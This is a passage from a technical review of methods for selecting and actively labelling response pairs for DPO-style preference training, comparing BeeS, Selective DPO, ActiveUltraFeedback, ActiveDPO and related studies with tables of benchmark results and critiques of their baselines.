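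| Model | Length-controlled, all pairs | Length-controlled, BeeS | Raw, all pairs | Raw, BeeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 17.32 | 19.53 | 15.30 | 19.09 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28.64 | 30.03 | 26.54 | 30.46 |
| Llama-3-8B base, Instruct model's responses | 19.92 | 21.67 | 16.45 | 20.01 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, own responses | 32.31 | 36.36 | 32.44 | 36.47 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.00 | 26.04 | 18.77 | 20.53 |
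| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.67 | 46.20 | 38.24 | 43.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | 49.99 | 50.20 | 46.81 | 49.74 |

BeeS is ahead in every row. Its length-controlled gains range from 0.2 points for the largest Qwen model to 8.0 for Mistral, and four of the seven are below 3 points. Its raw gains range from 1.8 to 5.5. The paper's abstract gives a range of 3 to 8, which matches neither column. Deng and colleagues did not repeat any runs, and with 805 prompts the smallest of these gains could easily be due to chance.

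For the four Llama rows, they also trained models on 6,000 random pairs. The models trained on pairs chosen by BeeS scored 5 to 10 points higher on the length-controlled measure. Both subsets were the same size and took the same time to train on, so this is the best evidence that the choice of pairs matters.

Choosing the right margin helped more than combining the two. In each Llama row, the better margin used alone came within 1.3 length-controlled points of BeeS, which combines the two. The implicit margin was better on the original UltraFeedback, while the external margin was better on the version with Llama's responses. In three of the four rows, the worse margin did not match the full dataset. BeeS is therefore useful mainly when a team cannot tell in advance which margin to trust.

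Deng and colleagues also tried BeeS with iterative DPO. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five responses to each of 20,000 prompts, a reward model picked one pair per prompt, and BeeS kept 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.49% and a raw win rate of 54.99%, compared with 44.51% and 53.12% when it trained on every pair. (The paper's introduction swaps the two BeeS figures.) BeeS saved only training time, because all the responses still had to be generated and scored in each round.

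### Was the full dataset a fair opponent?

An earlier set of runs in the same paper raises doubts about the baseline. In these runs, Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets: TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH), and UltraFeedback. The figures are win rates judged by GPT-4, and those for UltraFeedback come from the original AlpacaEval, which compares responses with those of a weaker model.

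| Dataset | All pairs | 2,000 at random | Largest external margins | Largest implicit margins | BeeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 36.75 | 46.50 | 66.25 | 30.75 | 83.25 |
| HH | 92.00 | 84.25 | 82.25 | 92.25 | 90.25 |
| UltraFeedback | 80.99 | 82.86 | 91.18 | 89.81 | 91.68 |

Training on 2,000 random pairs beat training on the full dataset, by almost ten points on TL;DR (93,000 pairs) and narrowly on UltraFeedback. The full TL;DR run probably went on for too long or needed different settings. Every run made two passes through its data at the same learning rate, so the full TL;DR run took about 46 times as many steps as the run on 2,000 pairs. Bad labels cannot explain the difference, because a random sample contains the same proportion of them as the full set.

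A full-data run with its own learning rate and stopping point would settle this, but none is reported. Without one, the jump on TL;DR from 36.75 with the full set to 83.25 with BeeS exaggerates the benefit of selection. The gain over the random subset, which scored 46.50, is still very large. The HH results were closer to what one would expect, with the full set beating the random subset by eight points and BeeS by two.

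The AlpacaEval 2.0 results are less open to this objection. Training on 6,000 random pairs did worse on that benchmark than training on the full dataset in all four Llama settings, so the full runs gained something from the extra data.

### A smaller β makes each pair go further

The AlpacaEval 2.0 runs used β = 0.1. When Deng and colleagues lowered β to 0.01 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on its own responses, 3,000 pairs selected by BeeS did about as well as the full dataset, which is twenty times larger.

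The reason may be that each pair's weight in the DPO gradient shrinks as its margin grows. Once the difference between the two log-ratios reaches 30 in training, the margin at β = 0.1 is 3 and the pair has almost stopped contributing. At β = 0.01, the same difference gives a margin of 0.3 and a weight of 0.43. A small set of pairs can therefore keep changing the model for much longer at the lower β.

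Training on a small selected subset can change the model too much. Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct at β = 0.01 on the 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the largest margins from a single source. Both models still answered most questions normally but occasionally produced repeated or garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than ten points. In the Mistral run, the log-probability of the chosen responses dropped from −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected ones from −600 to −4,600. The gap between them grew by 3,000, which lowers the loss, but both became much less probable, an extreme case of likelihood displacement. Either lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ or stopping after one pass through the data avoided the problem.

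The twentyfold saving therefore comes from both the selection and the new β. Anyone trying to reproduce it has to tune β and the learning rate for the smaller set, and should also tune them for the full set.

### Are the hard pairs too hard, or wrong?

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that some correctly labelled pairs harm a model because they are too difficult for it. Its method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset at random into two halves, trains a model with DPO on each half, and computes each model's loss on the pairs in the other half. It does this three times, averages the three losses for each pair, and drops the pairs with the highest averages. It then trains on the remaining pairs in order from easy to hard.

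Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback gave a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 27.1% for Mistral-7B, against 15.1% for ordinary DPO, and 24.9% for Llama-3-8B, against 18.2%. The DPO figures come from an earlier paper, so the runs may have differed in more than their data. In the study's own controlled runs, with the learning rate tuned for ordinary DPO, four models also did better on the easy pairs alone than on the full dataset in random order. Once the hard pairs were removed, sorting the rest from easy to hard made little difference.

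Selective DPO and BeeS overlap heavily. The DPO loss on a pair falls as its implicit margin rises, so ranking unseen pairs from lowest to highest loss is the same as ranking them from largest to smallest implicit margin. Both methods keep pairs that a model trained on other parts of the dataset already ranks correctly. BeeS also uses a reward model, computes its implicit margins with a small model and keeps far fewer pairs.

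The two teams disagree about what is wrong with the rest. To test whether hard pairs have wrong labels, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, and the models did no better. This doesn't rule out wrong labels, because if about half of them were wrong, reversing them all would introduce as many errors as it fixed. Their argument that the models' limited ability is the problem relies more on an experiment with Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes and a dataset of 7,000 pairs. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one, as one would expect if larger models can learn from harder comparisons.

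Results from Deng and colleagues fit this explanation badly. When they trained only on the pairs with the most negative margins, the loss fell as quickly as it did on the best pairs, but the resulting models were much worse than those trained on random pairs. Since the model learned these preferences quickly, the pairs seem misleading rather than hard to understand. The loss stayed high on pairs with margins near zero. The hardest half of UltraFeedback includes both kinds of pairs, so each team may be right about part of it.

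Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, accept that pairs with similar ratings are bad for DPO but argue against discarding them. MixDPO applies DPO to the pairs whose UltraFeedback ratings differ by at least 0.5, then uses the other 7,387 for SFT on the chosen response alone. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but its win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Raising the threshold to 1.5, which sends about half of the data to SFT, lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 3.8%, almost exactly where the model had started.

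MixDPO uses the whole dataset, so it saves no data. It also leaves it unclear whether comparing close responses helps, because SFT needs only one good response. In a close pair from UltraFeedback, the chosen response may be useful only as a good example to copy.

Pang and colleagues re-ran Selective DPO, using the losses that Gao and colleagues had released, and got conflicting results. With GPT-4.1 as judge, Selective DPO beat ordinary DPO on raw win rate but fell slightly behind on length-controlled win rate, with 8.9% against 9.4% for Llama-3-8B and 3.9% against 5.1% for Mistral-7B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored 3.3%, against 19.5% for DPO. A different judge might lower all the scores but would be unlikely to reverse the order by this much. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses, which could explain the difference between the two win rates. The low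 Instruct score suggests a badly chosen setting.

### Opposite rules that both report gains

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, start from the DPO derivation. At the optimum, the implicit margin of every pair equals its true reward difference, so the distance between the two shows how much the model still has to learn. They score each pair by its alignment potential:

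|external margin| − |implicit margin|

For Huang and colleagues, the best pairs have a large external margin and a small implicit one, whereas BeeS favours pairs in which both are large. The two implicit margins measure different things, so the rules don't necessarily conflict. DPO's implicit reward is zero for every response before training begins, so Huang and colleagues used SimPO's version, the log-probability of a response divided by its length and multiplied by β. Their margin shows which response the model considers more probable for its length before preference training, while the implicit margin in BeeS shows what a model has learned from 2,000 comparisons.

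The absolute values are meant to catch bad labels. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 and the language model preferred the right one by 5.5. Plain subtraction gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, which would rank this pair among the most valuable in the dataset. With absolute values, the score is |6.2| − |−5.5| = 0.7, which is below average.

Huang and colleagues compared the top 40% of pairs with a random 40%. The length-controlled gain over the random pairs was 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6.2 for Gemma-2-9B. They did not include the full dataset in this test, so the results show that the selected pairs are better than random ones, but not whether they can replace the full dataset.

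*Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (Diwan, Ergen and colleagues, 2025) directly contradicts the work of Huang and colleagues. Both use the difference between the two responses' length-adjusted log-probabilities under the untrained model. Huang and colleagues found that keeping the pairs where this difference is small, with no reward model involved, also beat random selection, whereas Diwan and colleagues keep the pairs where it is large, whichever response it favours. Training on UltraFeedback, Diwan and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score from 7.40 to 7.80 (on a scale of 1 to 10) with 31% of the data. Mistral-7B gained 0.17 with 70% of the data and almost nothing with less.

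The source of the responses may explain part of this. In UltraFeedback, different models wrote the two responses, so a large gap in probability may mean that one model was much weaker. Diwan and colleagues did find that pairs with larger gaps had larger differences in their GPT-4 ratings. Huang and colleagues used only responses from the model being trained, where a gap would mean something else. The evidence from Diwan and colleagues is also weaker. They did not compare against random subsets of equal size, so some of the gain could come from shorter training, and most of the gain disappeared at β = 0.1.

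### Measuring a pair's effect directly

All these rules use a pair's margins to estimate its usefulness. An influence function estimates more directly how training on the pair would change the loss on validation data. Measuring this exactly would require training the model with and without each pair, which is impractical for tens of thousands of pairs. The usual approximation is the dot product of the loss gradient on one training pair and the average gradient on a set of validation pairs. A large positive value means that a training step on this pair would also reduce the validation loss.

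*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. The low-influence pairs made the models worse at unseen comparisons. With the high-influence pairs, the loss on unseen comparisons fell and then rose again, a sign of overfitting, although these pairs should have worked best. The middle third gave the steadiest improvement. The paper suggests that because people's preferences vary, no validation set represents them perfectly, and pairs that match it too closely teach the model its peculiarities.

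Computing influence took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs on a 1-billion-parameter model, so the researchers replaced it with two scores that took five minutes. One is the implicit margin after a pass through the training data. The other is the difference between the model's loss on a pair and the loss of a second model trained on the validation set. They kept the pairs in the middle range of both scores, which were 52% to 64% of the training data. On AlpacaEval prompts, Llama-3.1-8B trained on these pairs beat its SFT version 87% of the time, compared with 78% after training on all the data and 76% after training on a random subset of the same size. Selecting by alignment potential gave 81%. On Qwen3-8B, the two selection methods performed about equally well. Llama trained on the discarded pairs still beat the SFT version 61% of the time, so most of those pairs were weak and few can have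 been harmful.

Discarding the pairs with the largest implicit margins is another apparent contradiction of BeeS. Here, though, the model had already trained on the pairs it scored, so a large margin partly means that it had learned the pair and had little left to gain from it. In BeeS, the small model had never seen most of the dataset.

The two papers are harder to reconcile on whether a pair's value depends on the model. In the influence study, different models led to different selections, which overlapped more within a model family than between families. But Gao and colleagues found that models from several families learned test pairs in much the same order, and BeeS used margins from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to choose data for Mistral and Qwen with good results. Most likely, some pairs are good or bad for nearly every model, while the value of many others depends on the model. Consistent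 with this, when Gao and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank data for a 7-billion-parameter one, the ranking helped, but slightly less than the larger model's own.

### Mislabelled pairs and UltraMix

Wrong labels are a simpler reason to drop data, and *When Data is the Algorithm* gives an idea of how common they might be. It used an independent reward model to score both responses in every pair of five public datasets. In the four general-purpose datasets, which include UltraFeedback and the Tulu 3 mixture, the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, which contains only code, where faults are easier to spot.

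The other 20–30% do not necessarily have bad labels, because many pairs contain two nearly identical responses and the reward model also makes mistakes. When Gao and colleagues reversed the labels that conflicted with a different reward model's scores, the length-controlled win rate rose by less than one point.

The researchers then built their own mixture, UltraMix, from the five datasets. A 70-billion-parameter language model rated each prompt for quality and difficulty and classified it by task type. The researchers kept pairs with good prompts where the reward model agreed with the label and gave the chosen response a fairly high score, and they removed duplicates. Models trained on the resulting 170,000 pairs were barely better overall than those trained on the Tulu 3 mixture, the best of the five. They were worse at coding and at following exact instructions, because the filters had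 removed too many requests for information and too many reasoning problems.

They repaired this by adding back 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, and then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs whose prompts had been rated average. Adding the last 3,000 raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on 14 benchmarks from 55.4 to 56.0. Filtering each pair separately can therefore remove a whole kind of task, and a few thousand average prompts may be worth keeping for coverage.

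The final mixture has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the Tulu 3 mixture. All eight models tested averaged 1.1 to 2.5 points higher across 14 benchmarks when trained on it than when trained on the Tulu 3 mixture. Most of these benchmarks have right and wrong answers, so the gain does not depend on a judge's preferences. However, the researchers adjusted the mixture after seeing results on the same benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks. The 30% reduction also applies only to the training pairs, because the researchers chose them from a labelled pool that included the entire Tulu 3 mixture and four other datasets.

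### The cost of choosing

Every one of these experiments began with a fully labelled dataset, and most then added work before the main training run could start.

| Method | Work before the main training run | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| BeeS | A reward model scores every pair; a small model trains on 2,000 pairs, then scores every pair | 10% |
| Selective DPO | Six models each train on half of the dataset and score the other half | 50% |
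| Alignment potential | A reward model and the untrained chat model score every pair | 40% |
| Probability gap (Diwan and colleagues) | The untrained chat model scores every pair | 31–70% in the best runs |
| Middle range of influence | The chat model trains on the whole training set once; a second model trains on the validation pairs; both score every training pair | 52–64% |
| MixDPO | None, if the dataset includes ratings | 100% |

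Selective DPO needs the most compute to choose its subset. It trains six models on half of the data each, which takes as much compute as three runs on the full dataset, so a team that trains only once would use less by training on everything. The influence-based method also sets aside 20% of the labelled pairs for validation. BeeS needs much less compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on all of UltraFeedback took about nine hours on four A100 processors, and training on a tenth of the pairs should take about an hour. Scoring requires no training apart from the short run on 2,000 pairs, and other teams can reuse the finished subset.

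None of this reduces the number of labels. Alignment potential and the probability gap could in principle do so, because their formulas take absolute values and give the same result whichever response is marked as chosen, so they could be applied to unlabelled pairs. Alignment potential would still need a reward model competent in the field, and such a model could supply the labels itself. The probability gap needs only the chat model, but Diwan and colleagues tested it on a dataset that GPT-4 had already rated.

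## Choosing which response pairs to have labelled

The methods in the previous section all start with pairs that have already been labelled. To save on labelling, a team has to choose which pairs to label before anyone has judged them, which is called active learning. Active learning has long been used in text classification, where annotators label the examples the classifier is least certain about. The choice is less obvious for preferences, because the comparisons that are hardest to predict may not be the ones that train the best chat model.

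### One round of active preference learning

*CoAct* (2026) defines active preference learning as a process that runs in rounds. Each round starts with a batch of prompts and several candidate responses to each. A scoring rule ranks the possible pairs, people or a judge label the highest-ranked ones, and the developers train on the new labels before the next round. Many scoring rules need an estimate of each response's reward and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. A common way to get both is to train an ensemble of several small reward models on the same labels, starting each from different random weights. The average of their scores is the estimate, and the spread is the uncertainty.

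Suppose an ensemble has scored four responses to one prompt. The numbers are invented.

| Response | Estimated reward | Uncertainty | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | ±0.3 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| B | 1.7 | ±0.4 | 1.3 to 2.1 |
| C | 0.2 | ±1.5 | −1.3 to 1.7 |
| D | −1.0 | ±1.0 | −2.0 to 0.0 |

The four responses form six pairs. Which one goes to the annotator depends on the rule.

| Rule | Pair selected | Reason |
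|---|---|---|
| Random | Any of the six, with equal probability | None |
| Most uncertain outcome | C and D | C's chance of beating D could be anywhere from 21% to 98% |
| Two best | A and B | They have the highest estimates |
| Largest optimistic gap | A and D | With A at the top of its range and D at the bottom, the gap is 4.3 |

The label for C and D would improve the reward estimates most. If the judge prefers D, the next update lowers the estimate for C, raises the one for D, and shifts the estimates for similar responses to other prompts. The label for A and D is almost certain in advance, but that pair gives the chat model a clear contrast between a good answer and a bad one. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) therefore separates methods that choose labels for training the policy from methods that choose them for estimating a preference model.

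### ActiveUltraFeedback

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine selection rules on the roughly 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback. They collected new responses to each prompt from 30 open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. They processed the prompts in batches of 64 and selected one response pair for each prompt.

The reward estimates came from an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen reward model from the Skywork series. Two extra terms in the training loss keep the uncertainty meaningful. One holds each network near its own random starting weights, so that the networks do not all converge on the same answer. The other keeps rewards centred on zero. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so without this term the networks could drift to different overall reward levels, which would look like disagreement.

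Three of the rules come from research on duelling bandits, the problem of repeatedly choosing two options and learning only which one won. InfoMax picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random reward for each response from its plausible range, takes the response with the highest draw, then redraws until a different response has the highest. In the example above, DTS always selects A and B, because neither C nor D can outscore A. MaxMinLCB uses worst-case bounds and also selects A and B.

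Melikidze and colleagues added two rules that favour pairs with a large difference in quality, an idea they took from research on pairing strong models with weak ones. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) pairs the highest-scoring response in one set of random draws with the lowest-scoring response in another. In the example, it selects A and D about 72% of the time, and otherwise pairs A or B with C or D in some other combination. DeltaUCB selects the pair with the largest optimistic estimate of the quality gap, which is A and D every time.

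A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, rather than a person, rated both responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the one with the higher average became the chosen response. Melikidze and colleagues then used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model on each finished dataset. In the table below, the DPO gain is the average improvement over the SFT model on four benchmarks, in percentage points. The last column gives the improvement of a separate reward model trained on the same pairs.

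| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Average rating of chosen | Average rating of rejected | DPO gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback's own recipe | 4 | 4.75 | 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 0 | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
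| DTS | 2 | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

DPO produced better models with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by UltraFeedback's recipe or by any of the bandit rules. If models trained on randomly chosen pairs had stopped improving well before 60,000 pairs, this comparison exaggerates the saving in labels. But DRTS still scored eight points higher than random selection with the same number of pairs, so the choice of pairs mattered.

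DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as they were designed to. This suits a company that tests two versions of a web page on real visitors and does not want to show them a bad one, but it gave DPO pairs of nearly equal answers. At the start of DPO training, every pair has the same weight in the gradient, however close its responses are in quality. Training on a pair rated 4.86 and 4.58 therefore pushes one very good answer down as hard as it pushes the other up, and the judge's choice between them may be little better than chance. InfoMax instead kept selecting small, older models because their quality was erratic. The preferred responses in its pairs were on average barely better than the rejected responses in randomly selected pairs.

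The pattern resembles the results for BeeS, which keeps labelled pairs with large margins. ActiveUltraFeedback predicts a large margin before buying the label.

Some of the table's precision is misleading. Melikidze and colleagues tuned each active rule on the benchmarks they report, while random selection had no settings to tune. When they repeated the active runs with five random seeds, DRTS averaged a DPO gain of 11.4 points and DeltaUCB 10.1, a little lower than in the table but still more than double the figure for random selection. For reward models, the five-run averages were 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as random selection's single run. Reward models also needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match training on the complete dataset without active selection, so any saving was much smaller.

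The advantage also depends on the loss. With SimPO and the full set of prompts, random selection gained 16.6 points and DRTS gained 18.1. With IPO, another preference loss, DTS did about as well as random selection. Random selection needed a large dataset to reach these scores, while DRTS came close to its best score with far fewer pairs.

### What the loop costs

The experiment simulated the saving in labels. Before the loop started, the researchers generated all 30 responses to every prompt and had the judge rate them, about 1.8 million in total. The loop then looked up the ratings it needed. This let the researchers test many rules on the same data, but a real project would have the judge rate only the selected pairs.

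Generating the responses took about 600 GPU-hours, rating them took another 600, and the loop took 32. If the judge had rated only two responses per prompt, rating would have taken about 40 GPU-hours, for a total of roughly 670. With an AI judge, selecting which responses to rate therefore saves a little under half of the GPU-hours for the same number of prompts. The saving would be much larger for a team that pays people to label, because human labels are far more expensive than generated responses.

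The method also relies on the comparisons used to train the frozen Skywork model to distinguish good responses from bad ones before the loop began. The 20 small networks estimated rewards from that model's internal representation of each response. Melikidze and colleagues don't report a test that selects the best and worst responses using only the Skywork model's own scores, with no uncertainty estimates or updates, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from active learning and how much from starting with a good reward model. In a specialised field with no good reward model, the early rounds could be much less efficient.

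### The case for close comparisons

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend labelling nearly the opposite pairs. They want a reward model that orders every pair in a pool correctly with as few labels as possible. A pair needs no further labels once the plausible range of its reward gap lies entirely on one side of zero, even if that range is wide.

Their simpler algorithm selects the pair with the highest value of

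uncertainty of the gap − |estimated gap|

If a pair has an estimated gap of 3 ± 2, the better response is already clear and the pair scores −1. A pair with a gap of 0.2 ± 1 scores 0.8, so it goes to the annotator first, even though its range is half as wide.

Zhao and Jun construct an example to show how much this can reduce labelling. It has d unrelated pairs, one with a small gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. A rule based only on uncertainty spreads its labels evenly and needs a number proportional to d/ε². Their rule concentrates labels on the close pair and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

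The more elaborate algorithm has a proven, problem-specific bound on the number of labels it needs, but it has to collect a second label for every comparison it selected, because the bound does not hold for labels that influenced which pairs came next. The theory also assumes that reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

This does not contradict the results for DRTS, because the goals differ. A reward model that must order every pair correctly has to learn about pairs of similar quality, whereas a chat model loses little if it cannot distinguish between two good answers. In ActiveUltraFeedback, InfoMax was about as good as random selection for training reward models but much worse for DPO. Zhao and Jun do not establish how a more accurate reward model would affect the chat model trained with it.

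### ActiveDPO

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, do without a separate reward model and use the policy's own gradients. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the prompt x, they compute

g = ∇r(x, y₁) − ∇r(x, y₂)

where r is the implicit reward. This is the direction in which a DPO step on the pair would move the parameters. The label only determines whether the step goes along g or the opposite way, so the direction is available before anyone has judged the pair.

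The score of a pair is

√( gᵀ V⁻¹ g )

The matrix V is the sum of g gᵀ over the pairs selected so far, plus a small constant on the diagonal. It lowers the score of pairs whose g lies in directions that earlier pairs have covered. For example, if a model has two parameters and V starts as the identity matrix, a pair with g = (1, 0) scores 1. An identical pair scores 0.71 after one such selection and 0.5 after three, while a pair with g = (0, 1) still scores 1. The rule therefore favours pairs that would change the model in new ways.

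The score leaves out the DPO weight σ(−margin), so a pair that the policy already orders with confidence can still score highly.

A language model has billions of parameters, so Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of weights added by a technique called LoRA, and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same length, because response length biased the raw score. The paper is inconsistent about whether the raw score favours short or long responses. Scaling helped on a question-answering dataset but made little difference on summaries.

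In theory, with high probability, the error in the estimated reward difference between two responses is at most a constant times the pair's score, plus a small term. Labelling the highest-scoring pairs therefore targets those where the error could be largest. But the proof applies to a very wide, fully connected network trained with an extra regularisation term, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one of its steps has not been proved for transformers, the architecture of current chat models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes more generally that nobody has fully studied the quality of such approximations for deep reward models. Even where the bound holds, it applies only to errors in the estimated reward and does not guarantee better responses.

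In each round, the policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and the rule selected 50 for labelling. Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summaries of Reddit posts and on long answers to questions. Models trained with ActiveDPO generally earned higher average rewards than models trained on random pairs or on pairs chosen by two earlier active methods. On Reddit summaries with Llama-2-7B, the largest of the three models, all the methods earned similar rewards. Lin and colleagues expect smaller differences on larger models and noisier data.

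A reward model trained on human comparisons both supplied the labels and scored the results on 100 prompts. The experiment therefore shows that ActiveDPO matched this reward model's preferences with few labels, but people might have preferred different responses.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the best preference data depends on the model. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different examples, then trained both on each of three preference datasets. The same dataset produced the highest win rate for one copy and the lowest for the other. This supports using the policy's own gradients to choose pairs, though the datasets covered different topics and the test did not compare individual pairs.

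### Choosing by similarity

Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (AEPO), proposed a rule for choosing pairs that needs neither rewards nor gradients. AEPO samples up to 128 responses per prompt from one model and measures how similar their meanings are. It then selects two that differ from each other but are each similar, on average, to the other samples. Similarity to the other samples is a rough sign of quality, since a model's mistakes tend to vary more than its good answers.

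With the same number of annotations, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model beat its SFT version on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, 60.3% of the time when trained on AEPO's pairs and 57–58% of the time when trained on random pairs. On harmlessness, using AEPO's pairs raised the win rate from 68.3% to 71.6%. On helpfulness, AEPO scored slightly higher with one of the two evaluating reward models and slightly lower with the other.

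When Jinnai and Honda switched off the diversity term, AEPO selected the two most typical responses, and its win rate on AlpacaFarm fell to 55.3%, below that of random selection. As with DTS, two good responses that resembled each other made a poor training pair. Annotating all 128 responses to each prompt required 64 times as many annotations as AEPO and gave a win rate of 67.3%, so AEPO achieved only a small part of the gain possible from better pairs on this dataset.

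### When random pairs do just as well

Oh and colleagues tested active selection of response pairs as an alternative to random selection in online DPO, where the policy generates new responses throughout training. Their rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those for which the policy assigns low probability to its own sampled responses. From these, it selects the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margin.

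They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small, old reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5. They ran each combination with three random seeds and measured how often the trained model beat its SFT version according to the same judge.

Active selection brought no consistent gain. Random pairs led to a higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of judge, model and dataset, including all six that used a judge from the GPT-5 family. With GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B had a win rate of 54.7% when trained on random pairs and 49.0% when trained on selected ones, so active selection left it no better than the SFT version.

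The selection method takes 181 seconds per cycle on one processor, roughly twenty times the 9 seconds for random selection. At $3 per processor-hour, the extra time costs about $0.14, less than the $0.67 price of one human comparison. A team that paid people for labels would therefore save money if the method saved even one label per cycle. However, it saved none, which is a stronger objection than the extra time.

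The study also tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, which showed that the win rates were unreliable. With DeBERTa as judge, Qwen3-1.7B trained on random pairs won 98% of its comparisons on harmlessness, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 5 points. In another run, Gemma-2B was trained with Beaver, a reward model designed for safety. Its average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet its win rate had risen above 70%. Beaver apparently rewarded empty responses for being harmless.

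Active selection seemed to prevent some of these collapses. With random pairs, Gemma-2B's accuracy on harmlessness fell by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver as judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa. With selected pairs, it barely changed. The three random runs with Beaver had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, about what would result if one run lost 28 points and the other two lost almost nothing. Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar difference with DeBERTa.

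The protection did not extend to general instructions. With DeBERTa as judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points when trained on selected pairs but gained 1.1 when trained on random ones. With Skywork as judge, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B lost more than 9 points on average with both selected and random pairs. Because collapses were rare but severe and each combination was run with three seeds, it is hard to tell whether selecting pairs protected the models or the differences were due to chance.

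Oh and colleagues point out that they tested only one active selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. Selection might help even less with larger models, or those models might behave differently.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Source of responses | What the rule looks for | Compared with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 models | A large gap in predicted reward | Much better with DPO |
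| Lin and colleagues | The policy, three per prompt | New gradient directions | Generally higher reward, sometimes only slightly |
| Jinnai and Honda | One model, up to 128 per prompt | Typical responses that differ from each other | Better on two of three datasets |
| Oh and colleagues | The policy | High entropy, then a large implicit margin | No consistent gain |

The pool of responses probably matters most. ActiveUltraFeedback had 435 possible pairs for every prompt, many of them between a very strong model and a very weak one. When Melikidze and colleagues kept only the 15 largest models, the gain from DRTS fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With the five largest and five smallest it was 9.0, so variety mattered more than the number of models. Responses sampled from a single policy usually differ much less in quality, which leaves few pairs with large gaps to select. AEPO achieved gains with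 a single model, but it had up to 128 samples to choose from.

ActiveUltraFeedback used every prompt and chose between responses, whereas the rule in the random-selection study by Oh and colleagues compared two responses per prompt, so it mostly chose between prompts.

Whether a method seeks large gaps or uncertainty does not explain its results, since the rule that Oh and colleagues call uncertainty-based also seeks a large gap in its second step. The results differ because the methods estimate the gap differently. In ActiveUltraFeedback, a separate reward model predicts which responses differ in quality, whether or not the policy has learned the difference. An implicit margin measures what the policy has already learned, so the policy often has little left to learn from a pair with a large one. Lin and colleagues offer much the same explanation for the results of an earlier active method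 that also favours large implicit margins, which did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. The alignment potential of Huang and colleagues fits this explanation, as it also gives a pair a lower score for a large implicit margin.

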